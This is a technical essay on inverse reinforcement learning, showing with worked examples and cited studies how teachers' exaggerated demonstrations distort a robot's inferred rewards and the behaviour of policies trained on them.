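Exaggerating consistently may also keep the robot from asking whether the preference is real. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) observes that a feature varies little across demonstrations if the demonstrator is actively optimising it, and varies widely if the demonstrator is neglecting it. Its method uses this variation to find features that the demonstrations may have covered too thinly, then asks the person about them. In the paper's example, somebody carries a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances because it is hard to watch both at once, and standard methods treat the inconsistency as evidence that the laptop matters little. If a teacher instead crosses three blue tiles every time, the count doesn't vary, so blue would look like a feature that the demonstrator had optimised reliably, and the robot would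 have no reason to ask about it. The method would probably miss exaggeration because it is designed to detect neglect.

### Free and costly emphasis

So far the learner has assumed that each step loses 1 point. If we call the assumed penalty c and keep β at 1, the estimate from eight detours in ten is

w = (4c + ln 4) / 3

| Assumed penalty per step | Estimated weight on blue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 |
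| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 3.13 |

The demonstrations are the same in every row. The learner infers that the demonstrator received some reward in return for the extra steps, and the more reward it assumes those steps lost, the more reward it attributes to blue.

The relevant penalty is the one in the learner's model, which may differ from the one the teacher faced. In the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, steps lost no points, so participants who were teaching the task won as many points as those who were only doing it, despite the teachers' loops. If an engineer gave those recordings to a learner with a step penalty, each loop would look like a sacrifice of reward. Such penalties are common, and a learner can also learn one from data. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, in addition to its weights for road types and turns.

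Discounting has a similar effect to a step penalty. If the learner discounts rewards by 5% per step, a 10-point goal is worth about 1.5 points less at the end of the 8-step path than the 4-step one. Even with no explicit penalty, this difference would roughly double the estimate of 0.46.

Emphasis lowers the task reward, as the learner calculates it, only when the teacher passes up a better path. In Milli and Dragan's example, the grass and the pavement are equally good ways to the goal if grass is allowed, so a teacher who takes the grass for emphasis gives up nothing. The learner then has no loss to explain by inventing a benefit, and the 4c in the formula disappears. The cook's extra washing, by contrast, loses a point under any calculation that includes time.

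The first row of the table still shows 0.46 rather than 0, though. The reason is that the Boltzmann rule gives paths with equal rewards equal probabilities. The learner expects an indifferent demonstrator to split evenly between them, and a split of eight to two looks like a mild preference. For a general precision, the estimate divides into two parts:

w = 4c/3 + ln 4 / (3β)

The part with c comes from the apparent sacrifice and doesn't depend on the assumed precision. The other part comes from the uneven split and shrinks as the assumed precision grows. At β = 10, a detour without a penalty gives a weight of only 0.05, while a detour with a penalty of 1 per step still gives 1.38. If the learner assumed perfectly optimal behaviour, a detour without a penalty would provide no evidence against w = 0, because both paths would be optimal at that weight. A penalized detour would rule out w =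 0 and require a weight of at least 4/3.

Free emphasis creates no false impression of a sacrifice, but it can still shift a Boltzmann learner's estimate. If the teacher takes the free detour every time in the two-path example, the estimate again has no finite maximum. The prior with a standard deviation of 1 would hold it at about 1.1, compared with 2.2 for the costly detour.

A learner can't infer a false preference that is missing from every reward it considers. Milli and Dragan's literal robot considers the same eight candidate rewards as the imagined observer in the 2018 model. None of them makes orange worth collecting, so the robot can't infer that it is, however many visits to orange it sees.

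Ho and colleagues imposed a similar limit when they gave human demonstrations to Maximum-Likelihood IRL, an algorithm that searches over continuous weights by gradient ascent. They required the weight of every feature except the goal to be zero or negative. Under that constraint, the blue-tile estimate would rise to 0, the correct value, and stop there. The constraint suits a task in which colours can only be harmless or harmful, but it also prevented their results from showing a false preference for a safe colour, even if the demonstrations would otherwise have produced one.

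The distinction matters because people produce both kinds of emphasis. The loops over coloured tiles lost no points, while the risky jumps in the experiment with jumpers put the demonstrator at a disadvantage. But the jumps conveyed no information about what was valuable, so we can't tell from that experiment how far a literal learner's reward weights would move.

### What else lies along the detour

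A path rarely differs from its alternatives in just one feature. The update changes the weight of every feature whose observed count differs from its predicted count, so other features that accompany the emphasised one can be given weight too.

Suppose all three blue tiles lie beside a wall and the learner also has a feature for being beside a wall. The detour now adds 3 to both counts. If both weights start at 0, they receive identical updates in every round and finish at 0.90 each. Any other pair that sums to 1.80 fits the demonstrations equally well, including one in which blue is worth nothing and the demonstrator just likes walls. If only one of the blue tiles is beside the wall, blue finishes at 1.62 and the wall still gets 0.54.

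*CIVIL* (2025) analyses the same ambiguity in robots that learn to copy actions from images, without estimating a reward. In its example, a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to rely on the bowl. The paper shows that in a linear model, such correlated inputs leave infinitely many solutions for the weights. More demonstrations with the same arrangement don't narrow them down, so the robot also needs demonstrations with the cup and the bowl apart.

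The learner lowers its weights on features of the path the teacher avoids. Suppose, ignoring the wall, that the direct path passes one potted plant and the detour passes none. An indifferent doer would pass the plant on 98% of trips, but the teacher passes it on only 20%. Starting from 0, the learner's weight on plants falls to −0.54 while its weight on blue rises to 1.62. The learner wrongly infers that the teacher dislikes plants as well as that the teacher likes blue, although the teacher never considered plants.

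If the learner estimates the step penalty instead of taking it as given, some of the distortion can shift from blue to the penalty. The teacher's demonstrations contain more steps than the learner predicted, which suggests that the penalty is smaller. If the learner starts from the true values (0 for blue and −1 for a step) and updates both, it finishes with about 0.65 for blue and −0.14 for a step. Its error about blue is smaller than when the penalty was fixed, but it also believes that the demonstrator hardly minds taking extra steps.

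The error is largest when the emphasised feature is missing from the learner's list. The learner then has to attribute the four extra steps to features it can measure. If it has no feature for blue, and the wall runs along one tile of the detour, it assigns all 5.4 points to that single stretch of wall.

Research on physical corrections, in which a person pushes a moving robot and the robot infers what the person would have preferred, offers some evidence about this mechanism. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) derives an update with the same structure as the one above. For each feature, the robot subtracts the count along its planned path from the count along the corrected path, multiplies the difference by a step size, and adds the result to the feature's weight. The paper calls this all-at-once learning because one push adjusts the weights of all the features. In its running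 example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee down to a table. If a person presses the arm lower and accidentally tilts the mug, the update changes the weight on tilt as well as the weight on height.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested what happens when the robot lacks the feature a person means to correct. Each participant intervened once during a robot's task, and the researchers analysed the recorded correction with different subsets of features available to the robot. Even when the robot's features explained a correction poorly, the feature counts changed by a non-negligible amount, so a learner with a fixed precision made substantial updates to features the person had not meant to correct. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also describes how a single correction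 changes many features. Merker and colleagues warn that users may not cleanly separate the signal they intend for each feature, even when the robot has all the relevant ones.

Participants in these studies were trying to correct the robot's behaviour, not exaggerating to teach it. The studies show that when people guide real robots, the weights on unintended features change too. They don't measure how much a teacher's exaggeration adds to this effect. In principle it should add a good deal, because the update is proportional to the difference in feature counts, and exaggeration increases that difference for the intended feature and every feature that changes with it.

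Learners without a list of features have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Gleave and Toyer show that the update extends to rewards computed by a neural network, with the network's parameters replacing the weights. The algorithm then raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visited more often than predicted. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a teacher who circles on a blue tile may also raise the reward of a purple tile that nobody has stepped on.

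## Why are reward sizes overestimated in some cases and underestimated in others?

Teaching can also make a learner overestimate or underestimate the weight on something that really matters, depending on what other explanations the learner has for the behaviour. A learner that treats the demonstrator as reliable can only explain extra care that sacrifices reward by raising a weight. If it can attribute the extra care to noise instead, the weight may shrink or disappear. The learner can also underestimate a weight when the demonstrator teaches by avoiding something, because a literal learner expects some avoidance to happen by chance.

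### Doubling the safety margin

In a constructed example, a demonstrator passes an obstacle at distance d. Keeping that distance adds d² to the cost of the trip in extra travel. The risk of a collision adds w·e^(−d), which falls as the distance grows. The demonstrator knows w and picks the distance that minimises the total:

d² + w·e^(−d)

At the best distance, moving slightly further out adds as much travel as it removes risk, so 2d = w·e^(−d), which gives

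w = 2d·e^d

Suppose the true w is about 5.4, which is what the learner calculates from a doer who passes the obstacle at distance 1. A teacher who wants a pupil to notice the obstacle passes at distance 2 instead, and the learner calculates about 29.6. Doubling the distance has made the estimate more than five times the true value. By the true weights, the teacher's total penalty rose by only 1.7 points, from 3.0 to 4.7.

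The estimate rises so steeply because there is little risk left to remove at distance 2, so only a very large w could justify going that far out. How steeply it rises depends on the formulas the designer chose for travel and risk:

| Assumed travel cost | Assumed risk | w from distance 1 | w from distance 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | w·e^(−d) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 times |
| d² | w·e^(−d) | 5.4 | 29.6 | 5.4 times |
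| d² | w/d | 2 | 16 | 8 times |

Allowing for noise barely helps. If a Boltzmann learner with a precision of 1 compares margins from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, its best estimates are about 5.4 for the doer and 31 for the teacher.

Exaggeration can also lower the estimate. A teacher who thinks the learner is too nervous might pass the obstacle at half the usual distance to show that it is fairly harmless. The learner would then calculate a w of about 1.6, less than a third of the true value.

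### What a detour says about mud

Even without a formula for risk, the length of a detour sets a lower limit on the inferred penalty. If a demonstrator walks four extra steps to avoid a single mud tile, a learner that assumes optimal behaviour concludes that the penalty for the mud is at least as large as the penalty for four steps, because otherwise the demonstrator would have walked through the mud.

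*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which is about robots that teach people, uses such limits to measure how informative a demonstration is. In its example, a delivery robot earns 26 points for dropping off a package, loses 1 for every action and loses 3 for entering mud. The robot takes two extra actions to go around the mud, so an observer can infer that the penalty for entering it is at least 2 points. This limit is loose, since the actual penalty is 3, but it is correct because the robot takes only detours that are worth taking.

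Suppose a human teacher in the same world makes a four-step detour to draw attention to the mud. A doer would have walked through it, because losing 3 points is better than losing 4. The learner concludes that the penalty for mud is at least 4, which rules out the true value of 3. The detour sets no upper limit, so if the learner initially believed that every penalty from 0 to 10 was equally likely, its average estimate is now 7.

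The learner infers an upper limit on the penalty for mud when the teacher walks through it. If the teacher crosses a mud tile in another lesson to save four steps, the learner concludes that the penalty is at most 4. If the teacher also takes a six-step detour around mud for emphasis, no value fits both lessons, because the penalty would have to be at least 6 and at most 4.

A Boltzmann learner can reconcile the two lessons by treating one as a mistake, and its estimate of the penalty has no hard minimum. At a precision of 1, it estimates the penalty at 2.6 if the teacher makes the four-step detour in two of ten demonstrations, 4 if it is five, and 6.2 if it is nine. Consistent emphasis can therefore push its estimate above the minimum that an optimality learner would infer.

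### When teaching looks like noise

A learner that estimates the precision as well as the weights can explain a teacher's detours by adjusting either one. In the blue-tile example, with eight detours in ten demonstrations, if the designer rules out positive weights on blue and fixes the precision at 1, the learner estimates the weight as 0, which is its true value.

If the learner also estimates the precision, β, the result is much worse. For any allowed weight, the detour is worse than the direct path, so a demonstrator with β above 0 should take it less than half the time, but the teacher takes it 80% of the time. The model comes closest to this at β = 0, where it predicts an even split. The ten demonstrations are about 90 billion times as probable under β = 0 as under β = 1 with a weight of 0, so any standard fitting method will choose β = 0. But at β = 0 every reward predicts the same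 random behaviour, so the learner learns nothing about blue or anything else.

People's teaching demonstrations do make the fitted noise higher, although not this high. The noise levels λ that Ho and colleagues fitted in the coloured-tile experiment, where a higher λ means noisier choices, depend on which colours were safe:

| Safe colours | λ for doers | λ for showers |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, purple, cyan | 0.02 | 0.08 |
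| Orange, purple | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Purple, cyan | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Purple | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Orange, cyan | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Orange | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cyan | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The fitted noise is higher for showers in exactly the four cases where purple is safe. This suggests that the effect depends on the grid's layout as well as the intention to teach. The noise levels are also modest, since even at λ = 0.30, an action one point worse than another is only about 4% as likely.

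The increase could still change the size of the estimated reward a lot. When purple and cyan are safe, the showers' λ is 15 times the doers' λ. Suppose a learner fixes λ at 0.02, the value that fits doers, and then sees behaviour that matches the true reward at a λ of 0.30. It can fit that behaviour by dividing every reward by 15, which makes the 10-point goal worth 0.67 and a dangerous tile −0.13. This uniform rescaling is harmless unless someone adds a reward on the original scale. If an engineer adds a fixed fuel penalty of half a point per step, a two-step walk to the goal loses 1 point and gains only 0.67, so it is no longer worthwhile.

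*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) helps explain why estimates of reward size are so easily distorted. It studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task and assumes only that their average performance approaches the best possible in the long run (no regret). An observer can generally infer only the preferred action in each state from such a demonstrator. To infer how much better that action is, the observer must know how the demonstrator treats the inferior actions. The Boltzmann rule makes an assumption about this, which teachers violate by taking some inferior actions on purpose.

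*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a demonstrator's reward function and a model of their behaviour from the behaviour alone. The designer therefore has to assume the behaviour model or learn it from other data.

Designers who have to guess the precision may prefer to guess low when a demonstrator's errors are random, but a low fixed precision can increase the distortion when a teacher takes systematic detours. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its algorithm in grid worlds on demonstrators who made random errors, using four values of β that ranged from random to optimal behaviour. With little data, the algorithm did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they were, and slightly underestimating β generally seemed better than overestimating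 it. In the blue-tile example without the constraint, however, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the false weight on blue from 1.80 to 2.26, because a less reliable demonstrator would need a stronger preference to choose the detour so consistently.

### What the teacher avoids

A literal learner can also underestimate a weight without misjudging the noise at all. In the grass-and-pavement example of Milli and Dragan, a literal robot expects people to keep to the pavement half the time if grass is allowed and always if it is forbidden. If the robot starts out undecided and sees somebody keep to the pavement, it calculates

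P(forbidden | pavement) = 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3

If that person is a teacher, who would always use permitted grass, the probability should be 1.

Suppose that the penalty for walking on forbidden grass is 3 points and there is no penalty for walking on permitted grass. The literal robot's average estimate of the penalty for the forbidden grass is 2 points, because it still gives a one-third probability to there being no penalty. If the robot acts on this average, it would treat the grass as a third less harmful than it is.

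If the teacher instead walks on the grass, the literal robot concludes at once that grass is allowed, since nobody in this example walks on forbidden grass. The robot loses information only when the teacher avoids something, and many lessons depend on avoidance. For example, a teacher who visits every safe colour on a grid also implies that the unvisited colours are dangerous, but a literal learner treats the fact that they were not visited as only weak evidence of danger.

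Repetition reduces this error but not the false preference for blue. Each further walk on the pavement doubles the robot's odds that the grass is forbidden, so its average estimate of the penalty rises from 2 to 2.4 after a second demonstration and to 2.9 after a fifth. A teacher who stops after one walk, thinking the point is made, will leave the robot underestimating the penalty.

The inference is weaker still if the robot assumes people's choices are noisy. With an assumed precision of 0.2, it expects people to walk on forbidden grass 35% of the time. One walk on the pavement then raises the probability that grass is forbidden to only 56%, and the average estimate falls to 1.7. A learner that has lowered its precision estimate to explain a teacher's loops will therefore learn less from what that teacher avoids.

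A single lesson can also produce errors in both directions. Suppose the obstacle and the grass belong to the same task, with true weights of 5.4 and 3. A teacher who gives the obstacle twice the usual room and stays off the grass may lead the learner to infer weights of 29.6 and 2. The learner then believes the obstacle matters nearly 15 times as much as the grass, when it should matter 1.8 times as much. Because one weight is too high and the other too low, multiplying both by the same factor can't correct them.

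### How far can a small modelling error move the reward?

The teachers in these examples behave quite differently from doers. Whether a learner with a nearly correct model of the demonstrator always infers a nearly correct reward depends largely on what "nearly correct" means.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative result and a positive one. The negative result applies when actions are continuous, like the thrust of an engine. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two sets of reward parameters.

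Hong and colleagues' construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In an illustrative example, the demonstrator follows the assumed model unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case the model's probability is multiplied by a billion in a tiny interval around the only action in the dataset. If the interval is narrow enough, the overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence for a parameter below 0.001. The learner doesn't know this, so it infers something else. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice. A teacher also concentrates unusual behaviour in the demonstrations that the learner sees, but over whole detours and margins rather than minute intervals.

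The positive result is a bound:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real choices and the predicted ones, which is 0 when the two match. The bound requires the curvature of each action's log-probability, as the reward parameters change, to stay above a constant c for every reward considered. This condition is called strong log-concavity. The bound also requires that exactly one reward fits the data best.

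The bound is linear in the model error, but it can be very loose. If we treat each trip in the blue-tile example as one choice, the divergence between the teacher and a doer is about 2.7. If weights on blue can range from 0 to 1.8, c is at most 0.16, so the bound on the error in the weight is at least 5.8, while the actual error is 1.8. If weights can go up to 5, the curve becomes so flat that the bound rises to about 190.

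The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than these numbers. In grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators who overestimated their control over the environment or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, they used simulated demonstrators and a policy trained on recordings of 10 people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed too early. The reward error fell steadily as the learner's model became more like the real demonstrator, and there was no sign that a small modelling error produced a very inaccurate reward estimate. However, the unknown reward was always a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. None of the experiments involved teaching or gave the learner a separate feature to which it could attach a false preference.

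Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which modelling errors a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. They find that a learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none. A Boltzmann learner identifies the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the optimal actions most often. If it must rank every policy correctly, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value for the precision parameter.

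The condition about the most frequent action explains when the blue-tile lesson changes which path looks best. One detour in ten gives a false weight of 0.60, but the direct path still looks better on that grid. If the teacher takes more than five detours in ten, the detour looks better. The condition also excludes emphasis that sacrifices no reward, such as always taking the permitted grass when the pavement is just as good.

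In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they call very large. This contradicts their expectation in the 2022 paper that a slightly wrong discount rate would still lead to similar optimal policies. A small error about how actions affect the environment can also produce a distance of at least 0.5.

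The discount result relies on rewards that add a large bonus for entering a place and subtract it on leaving. With the right discount rate, the bonus and the deduction cancel and do not affect which policy is best. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.90, a bonus of 1,000 leaves 50 points uncancelled at each step. A reward built only from blue tiles and a step penalty contains no such bonuses, and the paper acknowledges that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of its negative results.

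The 2024 paper also proves that a model cannot be robust to small changes in behaviour if its behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does under the Boltzmann rule. For example, suppose two equally long routes differ only in one blue tile. At a precision of 1, a doer takes the blue route 50.25% of the time if blue is worth 0.01 points and 49.75% if it is worth −0.01. These rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but the behaviour differs by only half a percentage point. A teacher could easily shift the behaviour by more than that, and teachers often add emphasis where a doer would be indifferent.

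In that case, though, following the wrong reward loses only 0.01 points per trip. The distance measure doesn't capture this because it compares rankings, not overall scale. Hong and colleagues instead measure the squared difference between the reward parameters, but Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can be very close by this measure and rank policies in opposite orders, or very far apart and rank them identically. They also object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and give a simple navigation example in which the condition fails.

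For teaching demonstrations, the two lines of work are compatible. A better model of the teacher can steadily reduce the error in a small, well-chosen set of weights, as in the Lunar Lander experiments. But it isn't guaranteed to reduce the error in a flexible reward function, especially one that the robot will use in a different environment.

Later papers keep similar conditions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops the use of distances between rewards to study how much misspecification a designer must remove before the inferences become accurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors that come from limited data, but only for demonstrators who follow its model. For others, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but it may not be the demonstrator's own.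 *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a linear reward with known features. Its guarantees extend to demonstrators who depart from its model, with an additional error proportional to how far they fall short of the model's optimum, so a teacher who gives up more reward to teach would weaken the guarantee.

Two simulation studies suggest that using the wrong kind of model can make reward estimates much worse. In *Human irrationality* (2021), treating various irrational demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference far more than the irrationalities themselves affected a learner with the right model. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested a learner in a grid world with 25 possible rewards, where it initially gave the true reward a probability of 4%. When the learner assumed a fixed policy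 but the demonstrator was still learning the task, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. With so much data, the learner had probably become confident in a wrong reward, although the reported averages don't rule out that it was still undecided. A learner that knew the demonstrator was learning usually did well, even with the wrong settings for how they learned.

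## How does a policy trained on the distorted reward behave?

A wrong weight causes harm only when a system plans with it. In the blue-tile example, eight detours in ten lessons gave a weight of 1.8 to tiles whose true weight is zero. In the obstacle example, a doubled safety margin gave a weight of 29.6 to a risk whose true weight is 5.4. A system that optimises the first reward may never finish its task, and one that optimises the second may refuse a passage that the teacher would use without hesitation.

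### Circling on blue

With the false weight, each step onto a blue tile gains 1.8 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.8. If the blue tiles lie side by side, the system can step back and forth between them for as long as it likes. When the planner discounts rewards by 5% per step, doing this forever is worth

0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95² + … = 0.8 / 0.05 = 16

Suppose the goal is worth 10, or 9 after the penalty for the step into it. A system standing on blue next to the goal will choose to stay on blue, at this and every later step. Under the true weights, circling forever is worth −20.

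The teacher never did anything like this. Eight of the ten lessons crossed the blue tiles once, the other two avoided them, and all ten ended at the goal. The learner fitted its weight by comparing two paths that both end there, and never tested it against a path that doesn't end.

A time limit would make the circling less severe. Without discounting, the robot would circle until it had just enough steps left to reach the goal, then enter it. Someone who checked only whether the robot arrives would not notice the circling.

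With a discount of 5% per step, delaying a 9-point reward by one step loses 0.45 points, so circling scores higher only if blue is worth more than 1.45. The learner's estimate exceeds that when the teacher takes the detour in more than about 59% of lessons. A planner that discounts less is more vulnerable because it loses less by delaying the goal. At 1% per step, the delay loses 0.09 points, and a detour in a third of the lessons is enough to cause circling. Both thresholds apply the discount only in planning, because the weight was estimated without one.

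The system's behavior also depends on the learner's list of alternative paths. When that list included a path with an extra lap, the learner's estimate from the same eight detours fell from 1.80 to 1.23. With the lower estimate, endless circling is worth 4.6 points at a 5% discount, so the system goes to the goal. At a 1% discount, circling is worth 23 points, so the system circles instead.

The teacher stops and the system doesn't because their rewards have different structures. In the 2018 model by Ho and colleagues, a teacher receives a bonus for the change in the observer's belief, which can only rise so far. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents for long visual tasks, proves that a reward for progress, measured from 0 to 1, gives no net reward for going round a loop if and only if it equals some function of the new level of progress minus the same function of the old level. Around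 a loop, these differences cancel. The teacher's bonus has this form, with the observer's belief as the measure of progress. The literal learner replaces that bonus with a weight on blue, which doesn't have this form because it gives the full reward at every visit, so the total can grow without limit.

Researchers have seen the same failure in systems that learn from a trainer's approval. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) notes that treating human feedback as a reward function often induces "positive reward cycles" and unintended behaviour. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) calls this the positive circuits problem and credits Knox and Stone with describing it. A trainer who praises an action doesn't intend the learner to go back and repeat it for more praise. These trainers gave feedback rather than demonstrations,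 so this evidence makes circling more plausible but doesn't show that teaching demonstrations cause it.

### Refusing the corridor

In the obstacle example, keeping a distance d has a penalty of d² plus a collision risk of w·e^(−d). Suppose a corridor leaves the robot only 0.5 of clearance. With the true weight of 5.4, the total penalty for going through is about 3.5, but with the learned weight of 29.6, the robot calculates about 18. If another route has a penalty of 10, the robot takes it and loses 6.5 points by the true weight.

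In open space the same error is almost harmless. The robot passes the obstacle at distance 2 instead of 1, as the teacher did, and loses 1.7 points. In a test in a large empty room, it would look slightly overcautious. The larger loss appears only where the robot can't keep the distance the distorted reward favors and has to choose between passing closer and doing something else entirely.

When the alternative has a penalty of 10, the robot avoids any corridor that allows less than about 1.25 of clearance, including one with a clearance of exactly 1, the distance the teacher would choose when nobody is learning. With the true weight, the robot would take all of these corridors, because even brushing past the obstacle has a penalty of only 5.4.

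If there is no other route, the robot may not go at all, because a delivery worth 15 points outweighs a penalty of 3.5 but not one of 18. An onlooker might blame the motors or the route planner, although the planner is working correctly with the weight it has.

A designer would look for the two failures in different environments. The false preference is most dangerous where there is plenty of blue to circle on, and has no effect on a grid without blue. The inflated penalty matters most where space is tight.

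### Copying, matching and optimising

Some systems learn from demonstrations without optimising a reward. Exaggeration affects them differently, and we can infer how from what each one learns from the demonstrations.

Direct imitation learns which action the demonstrator took in each situation, without learning a preference for blue tiles. On the teacher's own grid, an imitator that reproduces the recorded frequencies takes the detour on 80% of trips. If someone repaints the grid without blue tiles, an imitator that goes by position will still turn off at the same place and waste four steps on the way to the goal. The reward learner will go straight to the goal, because there are no blue tiles for it to seek.

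Feature matching trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrations' feature counts, here an average of 2.4 blue tiles per trip. On the teacher's grid, this policy also takes the detour 80% of the time. On a new grid with a long blue strip, a system with the same target would still visit some blue tiles, wherever they lay, but would gain nothing by averaging more than 2.4 per trip.

A system that optimises the learned reward has no such limit. The teacher's detour scores −2.6 and the direct path −4, so the system takes the detour every time, more consistently than the teacher did. On the grid with the strip, it stays on the strip. But optimising can also remove a mannerism. If the teacher takes the detour in only four lessons out of ten, the direct path still scores better, so the system never takes the detour, whereas an imitator would still take it 40% of the time.

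The corridor produces a similar difference between the methods. An imitator was trained only on passes at distance 2, so its behavior at 0.5 depends on how its network extrapolates. It might slow down, scrape the wall or drive through without trouble. It has no particular tendency to choose a route with a penalty of 10, because the teacher never demonstrated that choice and making it requires a planner that weighs the risk against the travel.

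An imitator can also end up circling, even without any reward for blue. Suppose a teacher makes two laps over a tile and leaves on the third visit. An imitator whose only input is its current position has two examples of starting a lap there and one of leaving. If it chooses at random in those proportions, it makes two laps on average, but it makes none a third of the time and five or more 13% of the time. If it always picks the most common action, it never leaves. Giving it a memory of its recent moves would solve this, provided it learns to use the memory.

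A pause is the limiting case of a loop. A demonstrator who holds still for twenty frames before a difficult grasp provides twenty examples of staying and one of moving, all from nearly the same position. Experiments described below show that robots trained on human demonstrations do get stuck at such pauses.

### How much exaggeration observers accept

People around a robot that has learned exaggerated movements will try to work out what those movements mean. Robotics researchers have studied how robots can use exaggerated motion to show people what they are doing. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects, from legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal quickly, and find that the two can conflict. If a robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle of two, moving its hand straight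 there is predictable, but swinging it out to the right first is more legible.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe how the robot computes the swing. It assumes an observer who expects efficient motion and compares the path so far with the best path to each possible goal. The worse the path is by comparison, the less probable the observer considers that goal, according to the Boltzmann choice rule. The robot then adjusts its path to raise the probability of its real goal, with more emphasis on the early part of the movement.

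This calculation sets no limit on how widely the robot swings. Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals and a simple measure of efficiency, a wider swing always improves the score a little, however absurd the path already is. They also found that the optimised path may pass much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because the obstacle lies on the side away from the other goal. If a human teacher did the same, a literal learner would infer that the obstacle hardly matters. A robot trained on that reward would take too many risks in corridors, unlike the overly cautious robot in the earlier example.

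To test the distinction, the researchers recruited 432 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, scoring more for earlier correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p = .019). Guessing at random moments would average 2.5. Both effects were small.

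HERB was an exception, since people did not find its direct reach more predictable than the exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people, without technical backgrounds, what they would expect, and each described a different path for a different reason. One thought the robot's large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected the arm to move one joint at a time. An observer has to know what the ordinary movement would look like to recognise an exaggerated one, and people don't agree on that for an unfamiliar body. A learner that watches people operate a robot faces the same difficulty.

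A second study tested how inefficient a robot's path can be and still be legible. The researchers limited the path's inefficiency, calling this limit a trust region, and made seven paths for the moving dot. One was the most efficient path, and the others had limits that doubled from 10 to 320. In 297 usable responses, every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the efficient one. The legibility score was highest at 40 and, to the researchers' surprise, did not fall significantly even at 320, because most people who saw that path stopped the video almost at once and guessed correctly.

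They suspected that the middle of the extreme path was confusing people who waited, so they showed 90 new participants the first half of a path and then asked which goal the dot was heading for. Confidence, with wrong answers counted against it, was higher at a limit of 40 than for either the efficient path or the extreme one. Participants also reported a much stronger belief at 320 than at 40 that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < .001). Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) likewise report in *Generating Legible Motion* that users' confidence in the robot's intent drops significantly outside the trust region.

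People accept moderate exaggeration as a signal, but start to suspect some other purpose when it becomes extreme. A literal learner instead attributes even the smallest detour to the value of something along the way, and infers a larger value from a larger detour. People in the study could also conclude "neither of these", which a learner with a fixed list of features can't do.

The results also suggest that a robot that learns exaggerated motion from its teacher could mislead bystanders. The robot in these studies swung to the right because its goal was on the right. If a robot's learned reward favors wide swings, it may make them even when they don't indicate its goal, and bystanders who read them as signals would expect it to go somewhere else. None of these experiments tested a robot whose exaggeration came from its training.

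### Exaggeration as an agreed signal

People can also get good results by exaggerating for a machine. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot infers the target from the inputs, using a Boltzmann model, and helps. Pointing straight at a soup can worked, but pointing well to the left of it, away from a notepad, let the robot identify the can from fewer inputs.

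Participants didn't know this at first. In one condition, the arm taught them by drifting in the direction of the more informative input. At each moment, it picked the movement that would most increase its confidence in the most likely target if the person copied it. To keep the arm useful, the movement could give up only a limited amount of task performance, and this limit shrank to zero as the arm approached the target. Other participants read instructions from crowd workers, and a third group learned by trial and error.

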